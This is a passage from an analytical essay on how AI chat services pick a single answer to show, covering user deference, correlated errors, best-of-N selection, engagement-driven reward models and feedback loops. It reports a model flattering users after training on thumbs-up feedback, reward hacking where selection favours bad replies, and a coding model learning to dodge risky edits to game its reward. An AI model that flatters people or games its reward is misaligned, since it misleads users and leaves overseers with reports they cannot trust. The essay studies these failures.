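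The stake is different if we count the people who end up relying on the bad answer. By the same reasoning, showing that answer first instead of second misleads an extra fraction b[1 − c(1 − a)] of users. Among discerning users, that is about 18 in 100 with a list and 20 in 100 with a chat. Among deferential users, it is about 73 in 100 with a list and 78 in 100 with a chat. The number is therefore about four times as high for deferential users, but it barely changes between a list and a chat.

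Discerning users in a chat mostly reject the bad answer and then leave with nothing. When the bad answer comes first, 66 in 100 of them end up with neither answer, compared with 15 in 100 with a list. Leaving with nothing may only be annoying if they wanted a recipe, but it could be dangerous if the good answer was to go to hospital. If the bad answer could injure someone who follows it, the number of people misled matters more, so reducing deference would help much more than adding a list.

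### Can the same person be discerning and deferential?

The same person may be either kind of user, depending on the question. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), 180 people read AI responses, two thirds of which contained an error. Participants agreed with the faulty paragraph 24% of the time when they said at the end that they had noticed the error, 90% when they said they had only suspected one, and about 94% (by subtraction) when they reported neither. A vague suspicion seems to have made them only slightly less likely to agree, though some may have misremembered what they noticed.

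Across all the faulty responses, people agreed about 61% of the time. Setting b to 0.61 makes the bracket 0.65 for a list and 0.92 for a chat, so showing a single answer raises the stake by about 40%. This estimate is probably a better guide to a mixed population than either extreme in the table.

### How many people look again?

A c of 0.2 may seem too high, since the highest estimate from chat logs was that people repeat a request after about 5% of replies. But c counts only people who have rejected the first answer. If people reject a quarter of all answers, and a fifth of those rejections lead to another attempt, the overall repeat rate is 0.25 × 0.2, or 5%. The logs don't show how many answers people reject, and c depends heavily on it:

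| Share of answers rejected | c if people repeat 2.6% of requests | c if people repeat 5.4% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| 25% | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The true value could be lower or higher, because counting repeated requests is only a rough way to measure second attempts. For example, it misses users who point out what is wrong and get a corrected answer. If c is 0.5 in the chat, the bracket for discerning users falls from 0.84 to 0.60, which is still twice the figure for a list. For deferential users, it falls only from 0.96 to 0.90.

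People who are good at spotting errors may also be more persistent. If so, b and c vary together, and the calculation has to treat each group separately instead of using averages.

### When the next answer repeats the mistake

So far the model has assumed that the other answer is good. In a chat, it usually comes from the same AI model, which may make the same mistake again. Let s be the chance that the next answer is bad too. The bracket then becomes

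1 − c(1 − s)(1 − b)

When s is 0.5, the bracket for discerning chat users rises from 0.84 to 0.92. If the results on a list shared errors just as often, the bracket for discerning list users would rise from 0.28 to 0.64. Shared errors raise the stake in both formats, but they narrow the gap between them. Reading further down a list helps less when the next page is also wrong.

Failures tend to recur on the same tasks. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents complete 45 documents for simulated company audits, eight times each. Claude Opus 5.5 met every grading criterion in 69% of its attempts. If its failures had been spread randomly across attempts, it would have passed all eight attempts on about 5% of the tasks. It did so on 44%, so all its failures were on the other 25 tasks. Retrying after a failure would therefore succeed at most about half the time.

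Coding agents show a similar pattern. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models on 280 chains of 20 coding requests. The models completed 38% to 67% of the chains on the first attempt and 60% to 84% at least once in eight attempts. If each attempt had an independent 38% chance of success, even the lowest-scoring model would have completed about 98% of the chains at least once.

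A second answer that is also wrong might still alert the user to a mistake if it differs from the first. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match when the same open models run with and without written reasoning. For the larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrong answers to maths problems matched 49% of the time with reasoning and 30% without it. On four-option science questions, the figures were 74% and 61%. The models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning, so users would see fewer wrong answers, but a larger share of them would be repeated.

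A second answer can still be informative. Suppose the first answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the second is also wrong in half of those cases, and two wrong answers contain the same mistake half the time. If correct answers always match, the two answers agree 87.5% of the time, and only about 3% of the agreeing pairs are wrong. When they disagree, the first is wrong 60% of the time. So the woman with the loan would learn a good deal from comparing two answers, though if they differed she would still have to find out which one, if either, was right.

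For some questions, however, regenerating the answer would never reveal a disagreement. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 extra samples. In the two model families they studied, the number of these errors stayed the same or grew slightly as models got larger, while the number of inconsistent errors fell. If newer models follow this pattern, regeneration will fail to expose a growing share of their mistakes.

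### Asking a different model

A user could also ask another company's assistant, which might not make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B consistently made the same mistake. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B consistently made that mistake too on only 9.6% of them.

Other studies are less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. In the coding experiment, when two models both failed on a chain, they first failed at the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with 5.4% if their points of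 failure had been independent.

These results are compatible because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas the 9.6% also includes questions that the second model answered correctly. Another company's model will often be right where the first is consistently wrong, but when it is wrong too, it may well give the same answer.

A second model seems to add very little to predictions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would mean the errors always rise and fall together. It puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

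*UpSkill* (2026) suggests thinking in terms of an "effective number of attempts", an idea from survey statistics. Pollsters use a similar correction when they interview several people from the same household. In its usual form, N attempts with correlation ρ between them count as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, two attempts count as 1.3 and sixteen count as 1.9. However many attempts a user makes, they never count as more than two. The correction is crude, but it shows why a second answer from a different source can be worth more than ten from the same one.

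### How much can a better choice gain?

The model with one good and one bad answer assumes that the choice matters. Often it doesn't, because the candidates barely differ. Suppose instead that the quality of the candidates follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Showing a random candidate gives average quality. A perfect selector, which always recognises the best of N candidates, gains σ multiplied by the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves. An imperfect selector gains that amount times the correlation between its scores and true quality:

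| Candidates (N) | Average percentile of the best | Gain, perfect selector | Gain, correlation 0.80 | Gain, correlation 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67th | 0.56σ | 0.45σ | 0.20σ |
| 4 | 80th | 1.03σ | 0.82σ | 0.36σ |
| 8 | 89th | 1.42σ | 1.14σ | 0.50σ |
| 16 | 94th | 1.77σ | 1.41σ | 0.62σ |

The last three columns all scale with σ. A perfect choice among four answers gains $103 on average if the value of the answers to a question varies by around $100, but only about $1 if it varies by $1. Each doubling of N doubles the computation but adds a smaller gain than the doubling before.

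The percentiles don't depend on the bell curve. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) explains that the best of N independent candidates ranks, on average, N/(N + 1) of the way up any distribution.

The two correlations in the table come from an experiment in choosing between computer programs. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which of two machine-learning programs would score better when run. It was right 79.4% of the time, while general-purpose language models were right 53% to 62% of the time. If true quality and a selector's scores are both normally distributed, a selector that picks the better of two candidates with probability p has a correlation of sin(π(p − ½)) with true quality, which is 0.80 for 79.4% and 0.35 for 61.5%. The weaker selector would need 907 candidates to match the stronger one with eight. Improving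 the selector can therefore take far fewer resources than generating more candidates.

### Where the bell curve misleads

The normal distribution describes rare, expensive mistakes poorly. Suppose one reply in ten to the loan question contains the $400 mistake and the rest are equally good. The standard deviation is $120, so the table gives a gain of $67 for a perfect choice between two replies. But a random reply costs $40 on average, so no selector can gain more than that. A perfect choice between two independent replies fails only when both are wrong, one time in a hundred, and gains $36. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plots measured scores for thousands of responses to single prompts and finds that they also depart from a normal distribution, mainly among the very best and very worst responses.

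For answers that are simply right or wrong, *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) calculates the accuracy of best-of-N from the two kinds of mistake a checker can make. If a checker for the loan replies approves 30% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the right ones, choosing an approved reply from two candidates cuts the error rate from 10% to about 4.6%. With more candidates, the error rate approaches 3.6% but goes no lower, because the checker can't distinguish the wrong replies it approves from the right ones. This calculation treats mistakes as independent, so real gains would be smaller. *Whether or Where?* (2026) analyses how accuracy can even fall as N grows if the very highest scores go to worse answers.

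How much candidates differ depends on the task and the measure. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) collected ten responses to each of 60 clinical cases. For Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B, the worst of ten scored about two thirds lower than a single typical response. For MedGPT, a specialised medical model, the worst scored about one third lower. If the scores were normally distributed, the worst of ten would lie 1.54σ below the average, so σ would be about 22% of the average score for MedGPT and about 43% for the other two. These models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

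In the audit experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 satisfied 96% of the individual criteria on average, so two of its attempts would usually look very similar. But it satisfied all of them only 69% of the time. If a single wrong figure can spoil an audit, the choice between two nearly identical attempts can matter a lot.

### Small differences across many messages

A difference too small for any one user to notice can still affect many people. ChatGPT users were sending 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, or 17.5 billion a week, according to TechRadar's *Google should be worried*. If a change in output selection raised the share of bad replies by 0.1 percentage points, users would get 17.5 million more bad replies a week. If they accepted 80% of those, 14 million would mislead someone, although many would be about unimportant things.

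OpenAI has published no newer total, but the number has probably grown a lot. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, compared with the more than 500 million that TechRadar quoted. If each user still sent as many messages, the weekly total would be up to 42 billion. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first, but the many new users pull the average down.

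Search figures offer a rough cross-check. OpenAI claims ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five on Google, though Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that the company hasn't explained how it compared them. Google handled about 14 billion searches a day in mid-2025. A fifth of that would be nearly 20 billion a week, before counting requests for writing or code, so 0.1 points today might mean 20 to 40 million replies a week.

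For any one person, the change is tiny. Someone who sends 35 messages a week would get one more bad reply about every seven months. The company might not notice either, because to detect a rise from 5.0% to 5.1% with the usual statistical standards (80% power at the 5% significance level), it would have to grade about 750,000 replies from each version.

Google's ranking decisions affect even more queries, so scale alone doesn't make output selection more important than ranking. The two differ in how many users recover when the first item is bad.

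### Which view do people see?

Some requests have more than one good answer. The woman with the loan, for example, could get sound advice to pay it all off (view A) or to pay off half (view B). Which answer is shown affects how many people see each view, even if neither is better.

Search researchers use expected exposure to measure how likely a user is to see an item, averaged over all the orders in which the system might present the items. In *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020), Diaz, Mitra and colleagues propose that equally relevant items should get equal expected exposure. A system can achieve this by drawing the order at random, but not by using a fixed ranking, because one item would always come first.

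Suppose half of all users stop at the first view they see, and the rest continue with the same c as before, 0.9 for a list and 0.2 for a chat. Suppose also that the next answer in the chat always presents the other view:

| Policy | List: see A | List: see B | Chat: see A | Chat: see B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always show A first | 100% | 45% | 100% | 10% |
| Choose the first view at random | 72.5% | 72.5% | 55% | 55% |

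If A always comes first, almost half of users still see B on a list, but only one in ten do in the chat. A slight difference in score can put A first almost every time. If a reward model always scores A just above B, best-of-N shows A whenever at least one of the N candidates takes that view. If only 30% of the model's candidates do, a single random draw would show A to 30% of users, best-of-4 to 76%, and best-of-16 to 99.7%.

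*Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) distinguishes system exposure, which is what the system gives each item, from target exposure, which is what it would give under some chosen principle. Equal exposure for everything would be a bad principle because it would show the mistaken advice about compound interest as often as the sound advice. Diaz and colleagues describe a trade-off between spreading exposure evenly and giving it to relevant items. A provider could avoid the worst of this trade-off by choosing at random only among answers that pass a quality check, but the check would have to distinguish a different view from a mistake.

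Exposure can also be uneven among the sources that an AI answer cites. *When Attention Becomes Exposure in Generative Search* (Alipour, Kargar and Zihayat, 2026) examined answers about 44 blockchain organisations, each with a ranked group of people who promote it on X. In both Grok and Perplexity, each of the ten most prominent promoters received, on average, a share of citations 4 to 5 percentage points larger than that of a promoter in the bottom half. The sample is narrow, and prominent promoters may be cited more because they post more that is worth citing.

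Random selection makes exposure fairer across users, but it doesn't show any one user more views. Nine in ten of the chat users in the example see only one view under either policy. The woman with the loan might read that she should pay off everything, while her neighbour with the same debts and savings reads that he should pay off half.

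## What happens when providers select answers deliberately?

A perfect selector could gain a lot from a handful of candidate replies, but in practice companies score replies by something they can measure, such as whether the user keeps chatting. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, published by the chatbot company Chai in 2023, reports field experiments on how this affects real users. The experiments isolate the effect of selection well, because Chai kept the chatbot the same and changed only which of its replies people saw. However, the app's characters act as friends, mentors or fictional figures, so the experiments concern entertainment more than advice, and the models they used are long obsolete.

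### Best-of-4 on a live app

The chatbot was GPT-J 6B, an open language model further trained on novels. Chai used best-of-4, with a much smaller reward model scoring the replies. A control group used the same chatbot without the reward model.

Chai labeled replies as good or bad using 50 million partial conversations from its logs, rather than paying people to rate the replies. In one version, a reply counted as good if the user went on writing and bad if the conversation ended there. In another, a reply counted as bad if the user regenerated it.

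In the first round of A/B tests, which compare randomly chosen groups of users, Chai spent 12 hours measuring the length of conversations, or longer if a group had fewer than 20,000 sessions. It then tested the best selectors in a second round, with at least 10,000 new users in each group, and measured retention, the share of users still using the app a given number of days after their first conversation.

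Chai reports in its summary that selection made conversations up to 70% longer, although the largest gain in its results tables is 51%. Retention after 30 days rose by 30% in relative terms, so if 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have come back on day 30, 13 did. Conversations were 6.9% longer with eight candidates than with four, and 13.6% longer with sixteen. But Chai stayed with four because of the computing cost and because an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%.

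These gains come from conversations in which the reward model chose every reply, so they don't show how much choosing a single reply matters.

### Longer conversations or more return visits

The 30-day test compared three reward models with the unselected chatbot:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
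| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Selecting for continuation made conversations much longer, but selecting against retries had twice the effect on retention. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so this difference is probably real, but the combined model's lead over the retry model is less certain. Selecting against retries possibly worked better because users press the retry button when they are dissatisfied with a reply, whereas a reply can prompt one more message without making anyone want to return the next day.

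These are all measures of engagement, and higher retention benefits the company whether or not the replies are accurate or good for users. Chai didn't test either. Accuracy may hardly matter for a fictional character, but the effect on users matters a good deal when someone talks to an AI friend every night.

### The same chatbot with different goals

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) shows how much depends on the selector's goal. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot generated 20 candidate replies to each message, and a classifier picked one. The team trained several classifiers, each with a different definition of a good reaction, on records of how people had reacted to BlenderBot.

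Crowdworkers compared the selected replies with ordinary BlenderBot replies, and GPT-3.5 labelled which replies were controversial or unfriendly. The second column below is the share of comparisons the selected reply won minus the share it lost.

| Reaction the classifier selected for | Net preference | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | | 17.0% | 9.0% |
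| Any reply from the user | −1 point | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting for any reply raised the share of controversial messages to 24.5%, possibly because people reply when provoked. Crowdworkers liked these messages no better than unselected ones. Selecting for joy halved the controversial share, to 8.5%. The percentages come in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 messages for each method. With samples that small, the rise could conceivably be due to chance, but the fall probably isn't.

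### Flattery in GPT-4o

The best-known case of a company optimising for users' approval involved how a model was trained, not which of its answers was shown. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the reward that had limited flattery. Because training changes all the answers a model might give, users who regenerated an answer would probably have received another flattering one.

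OpenAI did make one selection, between the old version and the new one, based on similar evidence. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

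Users' ratings are bad at catching this problem because people tend to like flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI model. For some, the researchers set the model to endorse whatever the user had done. These people trusted the model more than the other group did and rated its answers about 9% higher in quality. They also rated themselves about 25% higher on having been in the right and reported being about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, though nobody checked who later apologised. A reward model trained on such ratings would tend to put the flattering answer first.

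### Selecting the errors in a score

Even a reasonable score becomes less trustworthy when a provider uses it to pick the best of many replies. Suppose a reward model scores sixteen replies to the loan question, and each score reflects partly the reply's quality and partly luck. The top-scoring reply will usually be a good one that was also lucky, so its score overstates its quality. The more replies there are, the luckier the winner tends to be. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

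Luck alone only makes the gains smaller. For quality to fall as N grows, the very highest scores have to go disproportionately to bad replies. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain how this can happen even when right answers score higher on average. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores is roughly

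μ + σ√(2 ln n)

With few candidates, the mean matters most. With many, the spread does. If wrong answers (w) have a lower mean than right ones (c) but a wider spread, their top score catches up at around

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

Suppose half of all candidates are right. Right answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A random draw is right 50% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring of 4 candidates gives a right answer about 65% of the time, but the rate falls to about 61% with 16 candidates and about 45% with 100. The formula puts the crossover at about seven candidates. If the wrong answers' standard deviation were 1.25, the crossover would be at about 3,000, and a provider that generates 16 candidates would not notice the problem.

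Yano and his co-authors also scored real answers to maths and programming problems, 10,000 for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model. Right answers had higher average scores, but with most of the six reward models they tried, the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some cases accuracy did rise and then fall as more candidates were generated. Their remedy estimates from the scores alone where the fall begins and stops generating candidates there. It improved accuracy in the cases where accuracy would otherwise have fallen, and used less computing. They tested it only on problems with checkable answers, so it may not work for advice.

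Another remedy is soft best-of-N, which picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. In a simulation by Khalaf and his team, the scores were misleading only for the top 5% of responses. With about 50 or more candidates, a well-chosen λ gave roughly 10% higher true quality than always taking the top score. But to choose λ well, a provider needs a sample of responses whose true quality it knows.

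Other results are more modest. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same problem in models that control robots. Soft selection helped somewhat, but no single setting was best for every kind of error. According to research reviewed in *From Curiosity to Caution*, providers can also reduce the problem by combining several reward models, but this doesn't eliminate it.

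Chai's continued gains at sixteen candidates don't show that it avoided over-optimisation, because its reward model predicted engagement and the company also measured engagement. If the replies had become worse for users in some other way, longer conversations wouldn't have revealed it.

### What a provider learns from one answer

To improve a reward model, a provider needs to know which replies were good, and it learns less from showing a single answer than from showing a ranked list. Someone who clicks the third search result has probably seen and passed over the first two, so the provider gets two comparisons from one click.

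Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NExT-Search*, argue that this kind of feedback has driven improvements in search engines for decades and that AI search breaks this feedback loop. An AI search engine usually gets at most a like, a dislike or a short comment on the whole answer, which doesn't show whether the fault lay in the search, the sources or the writing. Their paper presents a vision rather than an experiment, but other evidence supports part of their argument. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, evaluated the feedback tools in current products and found many hard to discover and unclearly worded.

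Most users give no feedback, and a user who leaves may be satisfied or may have given up, as *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) points out. Either way, the provider learns nothing about the candidate answers it didn't show.

Acceptance would be a weak signal of accuracy even if a provider could observe it perfectly. If users accepted 92.7% of right answers and 79.8% of wrong ones, as people did in the first Pennsylvania experiment, they would accept 92.1% of answers from an assistant that was wrong 5% of the time and 91.4% from one that was wrong 10% of the time. The provider would need about 29,000 replies from each assistant to detect the difference reliably, and a slightly friendlier tone in the worse one could easily hide it.

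### Follow-ups as training data

Follow-up messages contain more information than silence. If someone asks for a one-word answer, gets a sentence and complains, the complaint identifies the fault. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes learning from such messages by comparing how probable the model finds each word of its reply with and without the complaint in its input. But *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) warns that one message can imply several changes, each suited to different situations, or give no reliable basis for a lasting change.

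Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found users' follow-up messages to be a noisy training signal. They collected replies that users had complained about, had GPT-4o-mini write better ones, and trained two small models on the results. GPT-4o-mini either saw the complaint before rewriting or started from scratch. Models trained on the rewrites informed by complaints did better on short, simple test questions in three of four comparisons, but worse on longer and harder questions in all four. The researchers suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less closely.

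The feedback was also hard to find. In fully annotated conversations, GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Praise was rare, and some of it came from users who had just gotten a model to break its safety rules.

Polite users cause a further problem. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated small AI agents that worked by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. In one set of customer-service tasks, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked. The system that judged the customers' reactions read them correctly, but 80% of the attempts it chose for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. In a separate set of simulated shopping tasks, agents with more failures in their training data ended up performing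 worse. Stronger models fail less often, so the share of thanked failures should be lower for them, but their users may be just as polite.

Learning from users works better when the users can see the result. Cursor, a coding tool, trains its Composer model on how programmers respond to the model's work, and has released new versions as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.1% in an A/B test and that 2.3% more of the model's edits stayed in the code. The signal was still noisy, and at one point Composer learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because the reward couldn't penalise code that Composer hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

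### Random exploration and side-by-side comparisons

Providers can recover some of the missing information by showing different candidates to different users at random and comparing the reactions. A single draw does this automatically, but best-of-N nearly eliminates it. With sixteen candidates, the winner comes from the lower half of the reward model's scale only once in about 65,000 requests. If the reward model underrates a certain kind of good answer, the provider will hardly ever see how users react to it. Showing unselected replies to a small control group, as Chai did, still collects that information, but those users get replies that the provider expects to be worse.

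Side-by-side comparisons are more direct, because the same person sees both candidates. They still measure which answer people prefer, which isn't always the more accurate one. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing answers from two anonymous AI models that could search the web. Answers with more citations tended to win. In a sample of about 800 conversations, citations unrelated to the claim were associated with winning almost as strongly as citations that supported it (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). These are correlations, so something else about the answers may have attracted the votes. OpenAI also lists side-by-side preferences among the measures it uses in A/B tests, and its tests didn't stop the flattering update.

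Comparisons can reward accuracy in some settings. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for questions about scientific literature, voters clearly preferred answers whose citations supported their claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also found that people comparing research answers preferred fewer but more varied citations, and marked answers down when in-text citations didn't match the reference list. People who ask about research papers may be more able or willing to check a source than the average Search Arena visitor, so a provider could give their votes more weight when training a reward model.

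## Can several answers, or a better-worded one, restore checking?

Providers can learn what people prefer by showing them two answers side by side, and this could also prompt readers to check the answers. It works only if readers notice any disagreement and can find out which answer is right.

### One, two or three passages

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave their own answer, read one, two or three AI-written passages, and answered three questions about the content. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others said Germany. The researchers edited the passages so that they differed mainly in the country named and the details that went with it. Participants were not allowed to look up the answer.

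People who read contradictory passages thought less of the AI's abilities. Their average comprehension scores were about the same as those of people whose passages agreed. But once the researchers controlled for other factors, such as how many passages were correct and which came first, contradictions did raise the scores with two passages, though not with three. The score partly measures whether people picked the right country, and they did so less often when a wrong passage came first, even though they had all the candidates in front of them.

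The researchers also counted how often people gave up their own answer for the AI's. The table covers people who started with a different answer from the one that all or most of their passages gave:

| Answer in all or most passages | Switched when all passages agreed (two or three) | Switched when one of three disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 25 of 26 (96%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |
| Wrong | 15 of 16 (94%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

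One dissenting passage made people about 25 points less likely to follow the majority, whether the majority was right or wrong. The groups were small, but the pattern suggests that disagreement made people warier of the AI without helping them tell which answer to believe. One participant felt confident that the answer was Germany because two of the three passages named it.

### Ten answers, and the top two

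In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, a single GPT-4 response to a question and two sets of ten responses, one with similar sentences highlighted. Participants' questionnaire ratings of trust, workload and how human the AI seemed did not differ significantly across the three conditions. With so few people, the study could have detected only a large effect.

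In interviews, several participants said they had compared the answers for consistency, but they drew different conclusions. One who saw contradictory answers to a logic puzzle decided that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google". A third thought the variety showed how much the model knew.

Consistency is a good clue only if right answers recur more often than any single wrong one. In the logic puzzle, Keira and Clarissa each have a brother, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. Clarissa must therefore be the one with an elder brother, but eight of the ten responses printed in the paper begin by naming Keira. A reader who trusted the majority would be wrong. Answers from one model often share the same mistake. If all ten had done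 so here, the reader would have read ten times as much and been more confident in the wrong answer.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a shorter list, giving 46 people the two answers that GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a brief explanation. They chose questions on which the model was least confident, ranging from understanding long stories to spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77.0% of the time when the model was right and 61.0% when it was wrong.

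People who saw the suggestions answered 38.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 28.4% for people without them and 37.7% for the model alone. Most of the benefit came on questions the model got right, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the model got wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. People tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. No group saw only one suggestion, so the study doesn't show whether adding a second helped.

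The suggestions worked best when they made checking easier, for example by telling people what to look for in a long text. On tedious questions, people often used a wrong suggestion instead of working carefully. The same probably applies to any set of candidate answers. The woman with the loan can use a calculator to settle a disagreement about whether 2% outgrows 6%. If two replies disagreed about whether her medicines were safe to take together, she would know there was a problem but would need a pharmacist to solve it. If two replies differed only in tone, she would learn nothing new by reading both.

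### What happened to drafts and version histories

Some chatbots used to make alternatives easier to see. Swoopes and colleagues note that Google Bard could return three responses at once. Its successor, Gemini, still offered other drafts in August 2026, but only for some prompts.

ChatGPT users could once regenerate a response several times and pick the best version. In *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, the user ZhurinovBeket complained that earlier versions now disappeared. Someone replied that the "Try again" button replaces the previous response, and suggested typing "regenerate" to keep both. The thread is weak evidence of how ChatGPT works today, because it has no date and the reply may not come from OpenAI.

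When a new answer replaces the old one, users can't easily see where the two disagree. Extra drafts take computing power and few people seem to ask for them, which may be why companies haven't made them more prominent.

### Arguments for and against one answer

A provider could instead show one answer and include reasons to doubt it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned $0.25 for each correct judgement. There were 25 people in each of five groups, which saw different material alongside the answer:

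| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanation rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |

People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, though they still accepted almost half of them. They also accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the gap between 58.0% and 46.9% could be due to chance.

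Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fully support this. People accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by 21.0 points with the full reasoning and 20.8 points with the two-sided explanation, and both groups judged 60.4% of answers correctly. The two-sided explanation mainly made people more sceptical, which helps when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

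People rated the one-sided argument helpful more often than the two-sided one. A company that optimised for such ratings would therefore choose the explanation with which people caught the fewest wrong answers.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. For example, an assistant could ask the woman with the loan what she would do before showing its advice. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, forcing steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people tended to find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

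Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people who used an AI's recommendations to judge psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three steps meant to make people think did not reduce the influence of biased recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Such people may benefit most from being made to think, but may also be the most likely to rush through the extra step.

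Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on longer work by giving 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews. Before deciding whether the draft was ready, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if one of its steps changed, and a third did both. A control group had no extra step.

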